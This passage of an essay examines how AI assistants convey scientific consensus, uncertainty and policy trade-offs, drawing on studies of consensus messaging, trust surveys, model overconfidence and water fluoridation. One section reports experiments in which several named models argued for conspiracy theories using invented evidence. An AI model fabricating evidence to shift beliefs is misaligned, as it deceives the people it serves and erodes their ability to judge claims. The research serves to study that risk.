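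The Polish result shows why the correlation alone proves little. People who like a vaccine may assume that scientists like it too, or people may hold both views because they trust scientists. Timing may also have mattered, since Poles had been arguing about these vaccines for a year and many had made up their minds. A parent who has never thought about the measles vaccine may be easier to inform.

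### Do these messages provoke people whose identity is at stake?

Kahan has a broader objection to consensus messages. He argues that on some subjects, a person's opinion shows which group they belong to, so they have a reason to protect it. In a 2011 study, he and two colleagues found that people were much more likely to accept a scientist as an expert when the scientist's conclusion fit their own values. If that is right, telling conservatives that 97% of climate scientists agree could make them think less of climate scientists, which would drive political groups further apart.

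Telling people that experts agree can provoke *reactance*, psychologists' term for anger and counterarguing in response to attempted persuasion. Two of the studies reviewed in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) found more reactance among Republicans who saw a consensus message. But reactance doesn't necessarily move people's beliefs in the opposite direction. Rode and colleagues combined 20 American experiments with 19,200 participants and found average effects on climate attitudes of 0.11 for liberals, 0.08 for moderates and 0.06 for conservatives. The difference between liberals and conservatives wasn't significant, and other ways of changing climate attitudes worked about as poorly.

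An average can hide a small group whose beliefs move the other way. Kahan cites a 2016 experiment by Cook and Lewandowsky in which a consensus message backfired among Americans with strong free-market views. According to van der Linden and colleagues, Cook and Lewandowsky later could not replicate the effect in a larger American sample. In the 27 countries, people on the right and people with little trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates of agreement more than others did, mainly because they started with lower ones. Among people who started with the same estimate, those on the left tended to correct it more.

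That last detail suggests that identity slows learning without reversing it. Kahan's reanalysis also suggests this. Republicans in the 2015 experiment raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than Democrats did, but there was no significant evidence that their beliefs about the climate or support for action changed more than Democrats' did. The message taught them about climate scientists' views without giving them any particular reason to care about those views.

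When an assistant reports a scientific consensus, it can also explain why the consensus is valuable evidence. In *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus*, Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021) tested this approach in three experiments with more than 1,500 Americans who held false beliefs. They taught people why a scientific consensus is valuable and how to recognise one before showing them a consensus that contradicted their beliefs. For genetically modified food, this corrected more false beliefs than the consensus message alone, but it may not work for climate change.

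### From a sentence to a conversation

A one-sentence message can't respond to a person's doubts, but an AI model can. In a 2024 experiment published in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

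The facts seem to have persuaded people. In a follow-up, the same researchers changed the model's instructions to see which parts of the conversation mattered. The model stayed persuasive without trying to build rapport, but lost most of its effect when they barred it from using factual evidence. This is hopeful, since it suggests that many people hold such beliefs partly because they haven't heard a good answer to their particular reasons.

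*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that bear on whether claims have to be true to persuade people. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly told a model to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. In most of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. A separate AI system with web access checked the model's claims and also rated 91% of the theories false.

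| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against it | False claims when it was told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
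| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o was about as effective at raising people's belief in a conspiracy theory as at lowering it, and its standard safeguards made almost no difference. One participant was 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, and 99% confident after GPT-4o argued for this with invented evidence.

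Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments made it roughly two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and barely affected how well it debunked them. Some of the drop came from the roughly one in seven conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory, apparently because the facts supported that side. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. The instruction also made the model less persuasive when it did argue for the theory. The researchers didn't register this experiment separately in advance, and they call its results exploratory.

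Even without such an instruction, GPT-5.2 tried to promote a conspiracy in only 21% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to, and belief fell by 14 points on average. So a developer can build a model that resists this kind of request, but the other three developers hadn't done so in the versions tested. All four have since released newer models.

These participants were unsure to begin with, so the experiments don't show how a model could affect a committed believer or a firm sceptic. Costello and colleagues also found that after a second conversation, in which a model rebutted the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. The participant with the aircraft trails ended at 10%. But everyone in the study was corrected immediately, and a person whom an assistant has misled at home may never be corrected.

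### Why changing minds doesn't show that an answer is right

Goldman's test for expert testimony also applies here. Being persuaded is evidence only if a sound argument was more likely to persuade you than an unsound one. Standard GPT-4o shifted beliefs by about the same amount on average in both directions, so a shift of ordinary size is almost no evidence about which side was right.

A very large shift in belief is slightly better evidence that the model was debunking the theory, but it is still a poor way to check a claim about vaccines. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model was debunking the theory, compared with 7% when it was promoting it. If the model was equally likely to be debunking or promoting, someone who moved that far could be about 70% sure that it had been debunking.

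Checking each sentence for accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. Most of GPT-4o's claims were accurate even when it was arguing for a conspiracy. In the quarter of those conversations where its claims were most accurate, the standard model still raised belief in the conspiracy by 11.5 points, almost the same as its overall average. It could do this by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explained them. The same method would work on a population-wide question. An assistant could list accurate reports of illness after vaccination without mentioning how many children fall ill each week anyway.

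A company that scored its assistant by how many climate sceptics changed their minds would reward persuasive skill, which works just as well for a falsehood. Van der Linden, for example, told PsyPost in *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* that misinformation about the scientific consensus lowers support for action. The assistant therefore needs a separate check on whether its claims are true and fairly selected.

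Users are poorly equipped to make these checks themselves. People who already trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction the model argued, even when it was lying. Political identity made no reliable difference, which is a little surprising given Kahan's theory, although many of the conspiracy theories had little to do with party politics.

In the experiment with the newest models, debunking the theory had a larger effect than promoting it on only one measure, what participants would share on social media. Participants wrote a post about the theory before and after. Debunking reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory by 24 percentage points, while promotion raised it by less than nine. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. The posts were only an exercise, because having people publish them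 would have been unethical.

### How doubters experience these conversations

An assistant that contradicts people may teach them something and still annoy them. Chen and colleagues (2024) studied conversations between GPT-3 and more than 3,000 people about climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. People who doubted the science on climate change were clearly less satisfied with the conversation than people who accepted the science, but their attitudes moved further towards the scientific view.

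The doubters' larger shift is less impressive than it sounds because they had more room to move, as in the consensus experiments. GPT-3 is very old, and its manner may have contributed to the poor ratings, but newer models get a similar reaction. In the first of the 2026 experiments, people rated the model's arguments at 3.84 out of 5 when it challenged the theory they half believed and 4.11 when it supported that theory. They also found the challenging version less collaborative and thought it offered less new information, but they didn't find it more biased.

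Some of this is probably unavoidable. An invented fact is almost certain to be new to the listener, and people generally prefer to hear that they may be right. This becomes a problem when developers train a model on users' ratings, because the training would favour the version that promoted conspiracies. A doubter who dislikes an honest assistant can also switch to one that agrees with him.

On the other hand, people's trust in AI rose even after the model contradicted them. It rose by an average of 0.37 points on a seven-point scale after the model argued honestly against the theory, compared with 0.52 points after it used false evidence to argue for it.

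These studies measured attitudes and ratings, so they provide little evidence of what doubters understood afterwards. Someone's belief in a conspiracy theory can fall from 60 to 45 because the assistant sounded confident, even if they can't repeat any of its reasons. It would be more useful to ask doubters a week later why scientists think the sun isn't causing the warming, and what would change scientists' minds.

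### Informing and persuading

A good explanation often changes minds, so we can't tell whether an assistant was informing someone or persuading them just from the fact that they changed their mind. The difference is mostly in how the assistant chooses what to include. An assistant informing a parent about the measles vaccine picks the facts she needs to judge the question, including the rare serious side effects, while one persuading her picks whatever is most likely to get the child vaccinated and treats the side effects as a problem to manage.

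It also matters when the assistant brings up the consensus. If someone asks whether humans are causing global warming, the assistant should give the consensus and the main reasons for it. If they ask for a lasagne recipe, it shouldn't mention that beef production emits greenhouse gases. If they have heard the evidence and remain unconvinced, the assistant can answer their objections for as long as they raise them, but it shouldn't keep returning to the subject after they have dropped it.

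Kahan makes a similar distinction. He doesn't object to telling the public about a scientific consensus, and he accepts that people treat it as a good guide to policy, but he doubts the value of marketing campaigns built around it. A single message has such a small effect that a campaign would have to repeat it often, and Većkalov and colleagues expect the effect to shrink as people become familiar with the message.

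The harder cases are those in which someone mentions a false belief in passing. Suppose a mother asks for help planning a trip abroad and mentions that she is putting off her son's measles vaccine because she fears it causes autism. She hasn't asked about vaccines, but she is acting on a false belief, and the trip may expose him to measles. The assistant should speak up, as a friend with medical training would, by giving the evidence in two or three sentences, and then help plan the trip.

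The public-health case for going further is serious. Czarnek and Kossowska note that in 2021 the risk of dying of Covid-19 was around ten times higher among unvaccinated people, and that nearly half of Poles were then unvaccinated even though the vaccines were free. Conversations have much larger effects than one-line messages, and an assistant could hold millions of them at almost no cost. If a few minutes of unrequested argument would save lives, politeness seems a poor reason to stay silent. We don't usually object when a doctor raises smoking with a patient who came in about back pain.

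But the patient knows that her doctor is there to look after her health, and she can find another doctor. Someone who opens an assistant to plan a trip hasn't agreed to a health campaign, and may not notice one made up of small choices of emphasis over many conversations. Respecting her autonomy means letting her weigh the reasons and reach her own conclusion. She needs true beliefs to do this, which is a reason to correct her mistake about autism. Her autonomy is also a reason not to choose facts for their effect on her, because the assistant would then be weighing the reasons for her.

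Another, more practical worry is that an assistant that campaigns for public health needs someone to decide what public health requires. In the United States the obvious authority would be the CDC, which currently disputes the claim that vaccines don't cause autism. People who would welcome a campaign run by one set of officials might object to one run by the next, and the experiments with conspiracy theories suggest that it would be about as effective under either.

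When somebody has asked a question, the two cases conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4o debunked conspiracy theories about as well when it had to be truthful as when it could invent evidence. Selecting facts fairly is a stricter requirement than stating them accurately, and nobody seems to have measured how it affects persuasiveness. It might make some answers less persuasive, for instance when mentioning a rare side effect frightens a parent.

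The conflict remains for people who never ask, because a general assistant that waits for a question, or at least for a relevant mistake, will miss parents whom a campaign might have reached. Health services can reach some of them openly, through doctors, letters or a chatbot that states its purpose. In a 2025 trial by Hou and colleagues, Chinese parents with access to a chatbot about the HPV vaccine knew its purpose, and they were more likely than parents without access to get their daughters vaccinated or book an appointment.

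## Stating uncertainty without weakening deserved trust

An assistant that picks its facts fairly still has to convey how certain they are. Scientists and officials often worry that they will lose the public's trust if they admit doubt, and a developer could too. How much that loss would matter depends on whether the source deserved the trust.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people have towards a source, while trustworthiness depends on how competent, honest and careful the source is. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that we should aim for more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else, rather than simply for more trust, because people can trust a fraud too.

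Surveys measure only how much people trust scientists, not whether that trust is deserved. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Trust in scientists averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. People rated scientists' competence highest (4.02) and their openness to other people's views lowest (3.33). While 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, only 57% thought most of them were honest. If admitting uncertainty makes scientists seem more honest, it could increase trust where the public has more doubts. Cologna and colleagues also stress that low trust is sometimes warranted, for example in communities that scientists once subjected to unethical experiments.

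Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (2026) reports that 77% of 5,111 US adults surveyed in October 2025 were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public's interest, down from 87% in April 2020. The figure was 90% for Democrats and 65% for Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports much lower confidence in the people who build assistants. In a November 2026 survey, 33% had confidence in tech company leaders, a lower share than for the other groups in the survey. An assistant may therefore be more convincing when it names the scientists behind a finding.

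The health research foundation Wellcome (2026) surveyed more than 140,000 people in 140 countries in 2025. Gale reports in *Trust in science falls as Covid-era confidence fades, finds global survey* that 72% had at least some trust in science, compared with 80% in 2020 and 77% in 2018. Only 20% of people struggling financially trusted science a lot, about half the share among people living comfortably. Eurasia Review's *Trust In Science Falls Fastest Among Those Left Behind* (2026) quotes Mark Henderson of Wellcome, who saw some fragility but no "wholesale collapse".

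Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Das Vertrauen in die Wissenschaft sinkt weltweit* notes that in the US, unlike most of the world, science's standing has risen since 2018. That seems to conflict with Pew's figures, but Pew asks whether scientists act in the public's interest, which someone can doubt while thinking well of science. Much of the American change may also be in how much confidence people have. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that the share with at least some confidence in the scientific community has stayed above 80% since 1973, while the share with a great deal fell sharply in 2022.

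In February 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans had more confidence in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than in the agencies' leaders (*Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders*, 2026). That distinction seems sensible, given that political appointees had rewritten the CDC's page on vaccines and autism without consulting the agency's specialists.

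### What happens when people hear about uncertainty

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a topic such as unemployment or global warming. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and some saw it with a written statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

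People noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a range or in words, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. A likely reason is that a range limits the doubt. "Between 2.5 and 4 degrees" excludes 10 degrees, while "could be somewhat higher" leaves the reader to guess how much higher.

Nobody in those experiments had to act on the figure. Petersen and colleagues (2021) tested a harder case in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*. They showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes messages about a new Covid-19 vaccine. Some were vague and reassuring, and others openly described its good or bad features. People who learned of drawbacks were less willing to take the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance didn't raise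 acceptance, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

So openness reduced acceptance of the vaccine, which could lead to deaths in an epidemic. But some of that reduction was reasonable, because learning that a vaccine has a drawback is a reason to be less keen on it. The experiments also measured trust immediately, so they don't show whether the extra trust would persuade anyone to accept the next vaccine.

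People also draw conclusions when an answer doesn't mention the quality of the evidence. In experiments on eye protection against Covid-19, Schneider and colleagues (2021) told some people that the evidence was high quality, others that it was low quality, and a third group nothing about its quality. People who were told it was low quality trusted the claim less, while those told nothing reacted much like those told it was high quality. An assistant that doesn't say the evidence is weak therefore leads people to trust the claim more than they should.

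In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) found that expressing uncertainty as ranges or probabilities usually had either no effect or a positive one on how people responded. Disagreement among scientists was the only kind of uncertainty that consistently had a negative effect. Results were mixed for gaps in knowledge and for general reminders that science is never certain.

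This fits the experiments on false balance. When experts really disagree, an assistant must say so, but it can limit the doubt by specifying what they disagree about.

### The reversal on masks

On February 29, 2020, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that they were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus", and warned in the same message that a shortage would endanger health workers. Many people wondered why health workers needed something that didn't work. Adams didn't give possible reasons, such as health workers' training and closer contact with patients.

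On April 3 the CDC advised everyone to wear cloth face coverings in public places where they couldn't keep their distance, because researchers had learned that people without symptoms could spread the virus. The World Health Organization changed its advice in June. That month Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said in an interview that officials had been worried about supplies of masks for health workers.

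Changing the advice was reasonable, but the original advice was too certain. In February 2020 there was little good evidence on whether masks protected the general public, and Adams treated that lack of evidence as evidence that they didn't work. He could have made the same request in words that nobody would have had to withdraw later: "We don't know how well masks protect the public from this virus. Hospitals are running short, so please leave them for health workers."

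Nobody has isolated the reversal's effect on trust, and the timing fits poorly with the common claim that it caused the fall. Trust peaked at 87% in Pew's surveys in late April 2020, about three weeks after the CDC changed its advice. Wellcome's 2020 survey, which began in August, also found unusually high trust. Republicans' confidence then fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021, but that period included lockdowns, an election and a dispute about vaccine mandates. Wellcome's chief executive told Gale that its survey didn't establish a cause either, though he suspected that the politicisation of science had contributed.

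When Pew asked Americans about changes to Covid-19 advice in August 2021, about six in ten said the changes made sense because scientific knowledge is always being updated. But about half said the changes had made them less confident in the recommendations, which means many people must have held both views. In a 2022 poll by SteelFisher and colleagues, people with little trust in public health agencies mostly complained that recommendations were inconsistent and politically influenced. These explanations are weak evidence of what caused the distrust, though, because someone who already dislikes an agency can easily find a reason.

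Experiments give clearer evidence that trust suffers when a confident claim is later contradicted or reversed. Batteux and colleagues (2022) had 328 British adults read a government announcement about a Covid-19 vaccine that sounded either certain or uncertain, then gave everyone conflicting information about how well the vaccine worked. Trust in the government and intention to get vaccinated each fell about a third of a standard deviation more among people who had read the certain version. In five experiments with over 6,000 Americans, Kreps and Kriner (2020) found that playing down the uncertainty of Covid-19 projections could raise support at first, but that a later reversal could weaken the gain or even reduce trust in science.

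An assistant shouldn't accept that gamble, because it answers so many questions that some of its firm claims will certainly turn out wrong. A communicator who expects never to be corrected might accept it.

### An argument against full openness

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John challenges the idea that scientists should always be open with the public, arguing that openness can destroy trust that science deserves.

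Laypeople can't check most findings, so they judge scientists partly by whether those scientists behave as scientists should. But many people have an idealised picture of science, in which disinterested researchers follow a fixed method and agree once they have the data. Real science is messier, even when it works well, so people who see all of it may mistake normal practice for misconduct and reject well-supported claims.

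His main example is the theft of emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in 2009. In one email, a researcher mentioned using a "trick" on temperature data. He meant a clever technique, but many readers took it as a confession. Inquiries cleared the scientists of dishonesty, and the evidence for global warming was as strong as before. Yet the emails gave people who held the idealised picture a reason to doubt that evidence.

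John extends the argument to sincerity. A layperson needs to know whether a claim meets the field's standards of evidence, and a scientist's private hunch is a poor guide to that.

One reply is to correct people's false picture of science instead of hiding how science is practiced. Karen Kovaka (2021) traces some climate change denial to mistaken beliefs about how science works. Correcting such beliefs is a good long-term answer, but it may be slow. When van Stekelenburg's team taught people why consensus is valuable, the lesson helped with genetically modified food but possibly not with climate change.

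Another objection is that secrets come out. The stolen emails did harm partly because they looked like something the scientists had hidden. John could answer that declining to publicise every draft and quarrel isn't the same as keeping a secret. Kevin Elliott's *A Taxonomy of Transparency in Science* (2022) helps here because it separates kinds of openness by purpose, audience and content. Giving other researchers the raw data is different from showing the public a laboratory's emails.

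Petersen's experiments tested openness about a vaccine's features, but John is mainly concerned with openness about how scientists work, so the experiments mostly don't refute him.

The most serious problem is that dishonest communicators can use the same argument. The geneticists who hid their disagreement about safe radiation doses in 1956 thought the public would misunderstand it. A layperson can't tell whether scientists are withholding something harmless or something that would rightly change her mind. If scientists were generally allowed to withhold information, her trust would be less warranted, even if most of them used that freedom well.

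An assistant can accept part of John's point. When someone asks what is warming the planet, it doesn't have to describe researchers' quarrels, but it does have to convey how strong the evidence is. If someone asks about the quarrels, it should explain them honestly.

### The IPCC and GRADE scales

Scientists have tried to standardise the words they use for uncertainty. The IPCC gives its likelihood terms fixed meanings:

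| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's likelihood terms cover overlapping ranges, and "likely" means any chance of at least about two in three, including 99%. In 2021, for example, the IPCC judged that doubling carbon dioxide would "likely" warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C eventually, which leaves up to a one in three chance that the true figure lies outside that range. The IPCC also rates its confidence in findings, from very low to very high, based on the evidence and agreement behind them.

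Readers don't know the IPCC's definitions of terms such as "very likely". Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, had people in 24 countries read IPCC sentences and estimate the intended probabilities. Their estimates were too close to 50%, so they read "very likely" as less likely than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" as more likely. Printing the numerical range beside the words reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

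In medicine, many reviewers, including Cochrane's, use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate the evidence for each outcome separately, so the same drug can have high-certainty evidence on pain and low-certainty evidence on survival. Evidence from randomised trials usually starts at high, and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are biased, inconsistent, imprecise or only indirectly relevant, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large.

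Readers can easily confuse the certainty of evidence with the size of an effect. Cochrane's 2021 review found, with moderate-certainty evidence, that one dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was 95% effective at preventing measles. An assistant that shortened this to "moderate evidence for the vaccine" could leave a parent thinking that the vaccine works only moderately well. It could instead say that one dose prevents about 95% of measles cases and that reviewers are fairly confident in that figure.

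When a source gives a number for its uncertainty, an assistant should include it alongside words such as "likely", but it shouldn't invent one. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that when language models state their confidence as a percentage, they mostly choose values between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five, much as people do. "I'm 85% sure" may therefore reflect the model's habits more than the evidence.

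### How models overstate findings

Peters and Chin-Yee studied nearly 5,000 summaries by models that were simply asked for a summary, asked to work step by step, or told not to introduce any inaccuracies. Only 20 of the 100 original medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, meaning one that was unquantified, in the present tense or a recommendation. The table shows how many summaries out of 100 had one.

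| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

At worst, LLaMA's summaries contained broad conclusions 73 percentage points more often than the abstracts did. Across all models, telling them to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved.

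Nobody knows why the instruction backfired. Peters and Chin-Yee compare it to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but admit this is untested. A simpler possibility is that "accurate" doesn't specify what to preserve. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers instruct models to report results in the past tense. Asking for the number of participants, the effect size and the group studied might also help.

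The training that makes models helpful probably contributes to their overconfidence. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on a multiple-choice test. The average gap was under one percentage point before training on human preferences and about seven points after it. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that the people who rate answers for this kind of training tend to mark down answers that express uncertainty, so a model can earn better ratings by sounding sure.

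Tests can reward AI models for guessing when they are uncertain. In September 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. But o4-mini also got slightly more right (24% compared with 22%), so a test that counts only correct answers would rank it higher.

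A later test, AA-Omniscience, subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining. When Artificial Analysis published the first results in November 2025, only a handful of models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro answered just over half of the questions correctly, more than the other models, but when it didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Newer models have since replaced all the models in those results. The questions in both tests also have short answers, so a good score wouldn't show that a model describes the scope of a clinical trial correctly.

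### How people read a model's hedges

Even a well-calibrated assistant can mislead if users misread its wording. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When its answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more of their own answers right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

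"I'm not sure" describes the assistant's own limits, while "it's not clear" describes the state of the evidence. If the assistant doesn't remember what a review found, it shouldn't tell the user that the science is unclear.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how often language models' answers were right, and that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people judged more accurately whether the answers were right.

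A hedge is useful only if it appears on a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. It hedges 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. Hedged answers are then right 60% of the time (90 of 150) and plain ones about 95% of the time (810 of 850), so the user knows which answers to check. If the model hedges all 1,000, the user has to treat every answer as 90% reliable.

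An assistant that hedges everything avoids overclaiming, but it doesn't help anyone see that the evidence for measles vaccination is much stronger than the evidence for a new diet supplement. It would also breach the calibration rule that Anthropic sets for Claude, because saying "more research is needed" about a settled question misrepresents the evidence just as much as calling an open one "proven".

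Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found that the share of models' answers to medical questions with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. This matters little where the disclaimer was the same sentence every time, but it is a loss if specific warnings disappeared too.

### Rewriting one finding

In one pair of sentences that Peters and Chin-Yee published, the original abstract stated that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early beats from the heart's upper chambers. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The change of tense presents the result of one trial as a general fact. A lay reader may also take "does not significantly increase" to mean "doesn't increase by much", when it means only that any difference the trial found could easily be due to chance.

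Each day for two weeks, Marcus and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned each of 100 adults to drink coffee or avoid caffeine. The participants had 58 early beats a day from the upper chambers of the heart on coffee days and 53 on the others. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% fewer to 20% more on coffee days. Early beats from the lower chambers rose more clearly, from 102 a day without caffeine to 154 on coffee days.

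Suppose someone asks an assistant whether coffee causes extra heartbeats. An overclaiming answer would be:

> "Coffee does not cause extra heartbeats."

An overhedged one would be:

> "Coffee may affect the heartbeat of some people in some circumstances, but the evidence is limited and more research is needed."

The first is probably false, because it ignores the lower chambers. The second is true, but someone could have written it without reading the trial. A calibrated sentence would be:

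> "In a two-week trial of 100 adults, coffee made little or no difference to early beats from the heart's upper chambers (58 a day with coffee, 53 without), but people had about 50% more early beats from the lower chambers on coffee days."

The calibrated sentence is longer because it includes how many people took part, for how long, and how large each difference was. "Little or no" is fair because even the top of the interval is an increase of only about 11 early beats a day, out of around 100,000 heartbeats. The past tense limits the claim to the people in the trial.

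The sentence still leaves out whether the extra beats are dangerous, which is what most people asking would want to know. The assistant should add that the trial was too short to show this, and that anyone with a heart condition or fainting spells should ask a doctor. Unlike "more research is needed", that advice is for particular people, who can tell that it applies to them.

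## Separating scientific findings from policy choices: water fluoridation

Fluoride is a mineral that occurs naturally in water and protects teeth against decay, so many towns add more of it to their supply. Everyone on the supply drinks the same water, which means the residents have to decide together whether to add fluoride. By contrast, someone who learns that coffee might cause extra heartbeats can decide for herself whether to keep drinking it.

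Even if researchers knew exactly how many cavities fluoridation would prevent in a town, what it would cost and what harm it would do, residents who accepted every number could still vote differently from one another. One might want to spend the money on something else, another might object to the town treating people without asking them, and a third might care most about children who never see a dentist.

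### The honest broker

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four ways for experts to take part in such decisions and compares them to ways of helping a visitor find somewhere to eat. A "pure scientist" offers general facts about nutrition, and a "science arbiter" answers factual questions, such as which restaurant is nearest. An "issue advocate" recommends one restaurant. An "honest broker" describes the available restaurants and lets the visitor choose.

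An advocate would tell a town whether to fluoridate its water. An honest broker would set out what else the town could do, such as supervised toothbrushing in schools or fluoride varnish that a nurse paints on children's teeth, with the costs and benefits of each. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to experts who present the policy they prefer as if the science required it, which he calls stealth issue advocacy.

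Pielke accepts that facts can sometimes settle a decision. When a tornado is approaching a building, everyone inside wants to survive, so they only need to know where it is heading. Facts do much less to settle a dispute about abortion. Fluoridation is somewhere in between, since everyone wants children to have healthy teeth and brains, but people disagree about compulsion and about how much risk is acceptable.

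No list of options is completely neutral, because someone has to decide what goes on it. Pielke thinks a committee with varied members usually chooses the options better than one expert. An assistant isn't a committee, but it can ask the user what other options the town is considering.

### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't supply only the facts and leave every value judgment to citizens, as the honest broker seems to do. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner said we should demand much more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

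Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. A simple calculation shows how it affects a decision. Suppose a town already fluoridates its water, and the council hears that this might harm children. Let *p* be the probability that it does. If the council stops and the water was harmless, it has acted on a false alarm, at a cost *F* in extra tooth decay. If it carries on and the water was harmful, it has missed a real danger, at a cost *M*. The expected cost of stopping is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected cost of carrying on is *p* × *M*. Stopping is better when

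*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Someone who thinks missing a real harm would be four times as bad as a false alarm should vote to stop fluoridation if the probability of harm is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The threshold is 5% for someone who thinks it would be 19 times as bad, and 50% for someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad. If scientists put the probability of harm at 10%, only the person with the 5% threshold should vote to stop, even though all three accept the scientists' estimate.

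The formula allows only two options and ignores the cost of switching between them. It also adds up harms to different people as if they all fell on one person, even though a child without a dentist might get most of the benefit and an unborn child most of the risk.

Real statements about fluoride contain thresholds like these, usually without showing the arithmetic behind them. In 2024 Edward Chen, a federal judge in California, ruled that fluoridation at the usual US level posed an unreasonable risk to children's IQ. His ruling "does not conclude with certainty that fluoridated water is injurious to public health" (quoted in National Law Review's *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case*), but he found enough risk to require a response from regulators. The epidemiologist David Savitz applied a different threshold, writing in an editorial that it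 was "foolhardy" to interfere with fluoridation without compelling evidence of harm or clear evidence that it has no benefit (quoted in ADA News' *New study finds US fluoride exposure linked to better adolescent cognitive performance*). Chen and Savitz may also interpret the studies differently, but even if they agreed on every study, they could still disagree about what to do.

### Can scientists leave the threshold to others?

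Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that one finding has many uses. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough to give to animals but not to children, so no single threshold would suit everyone who relies on the result.

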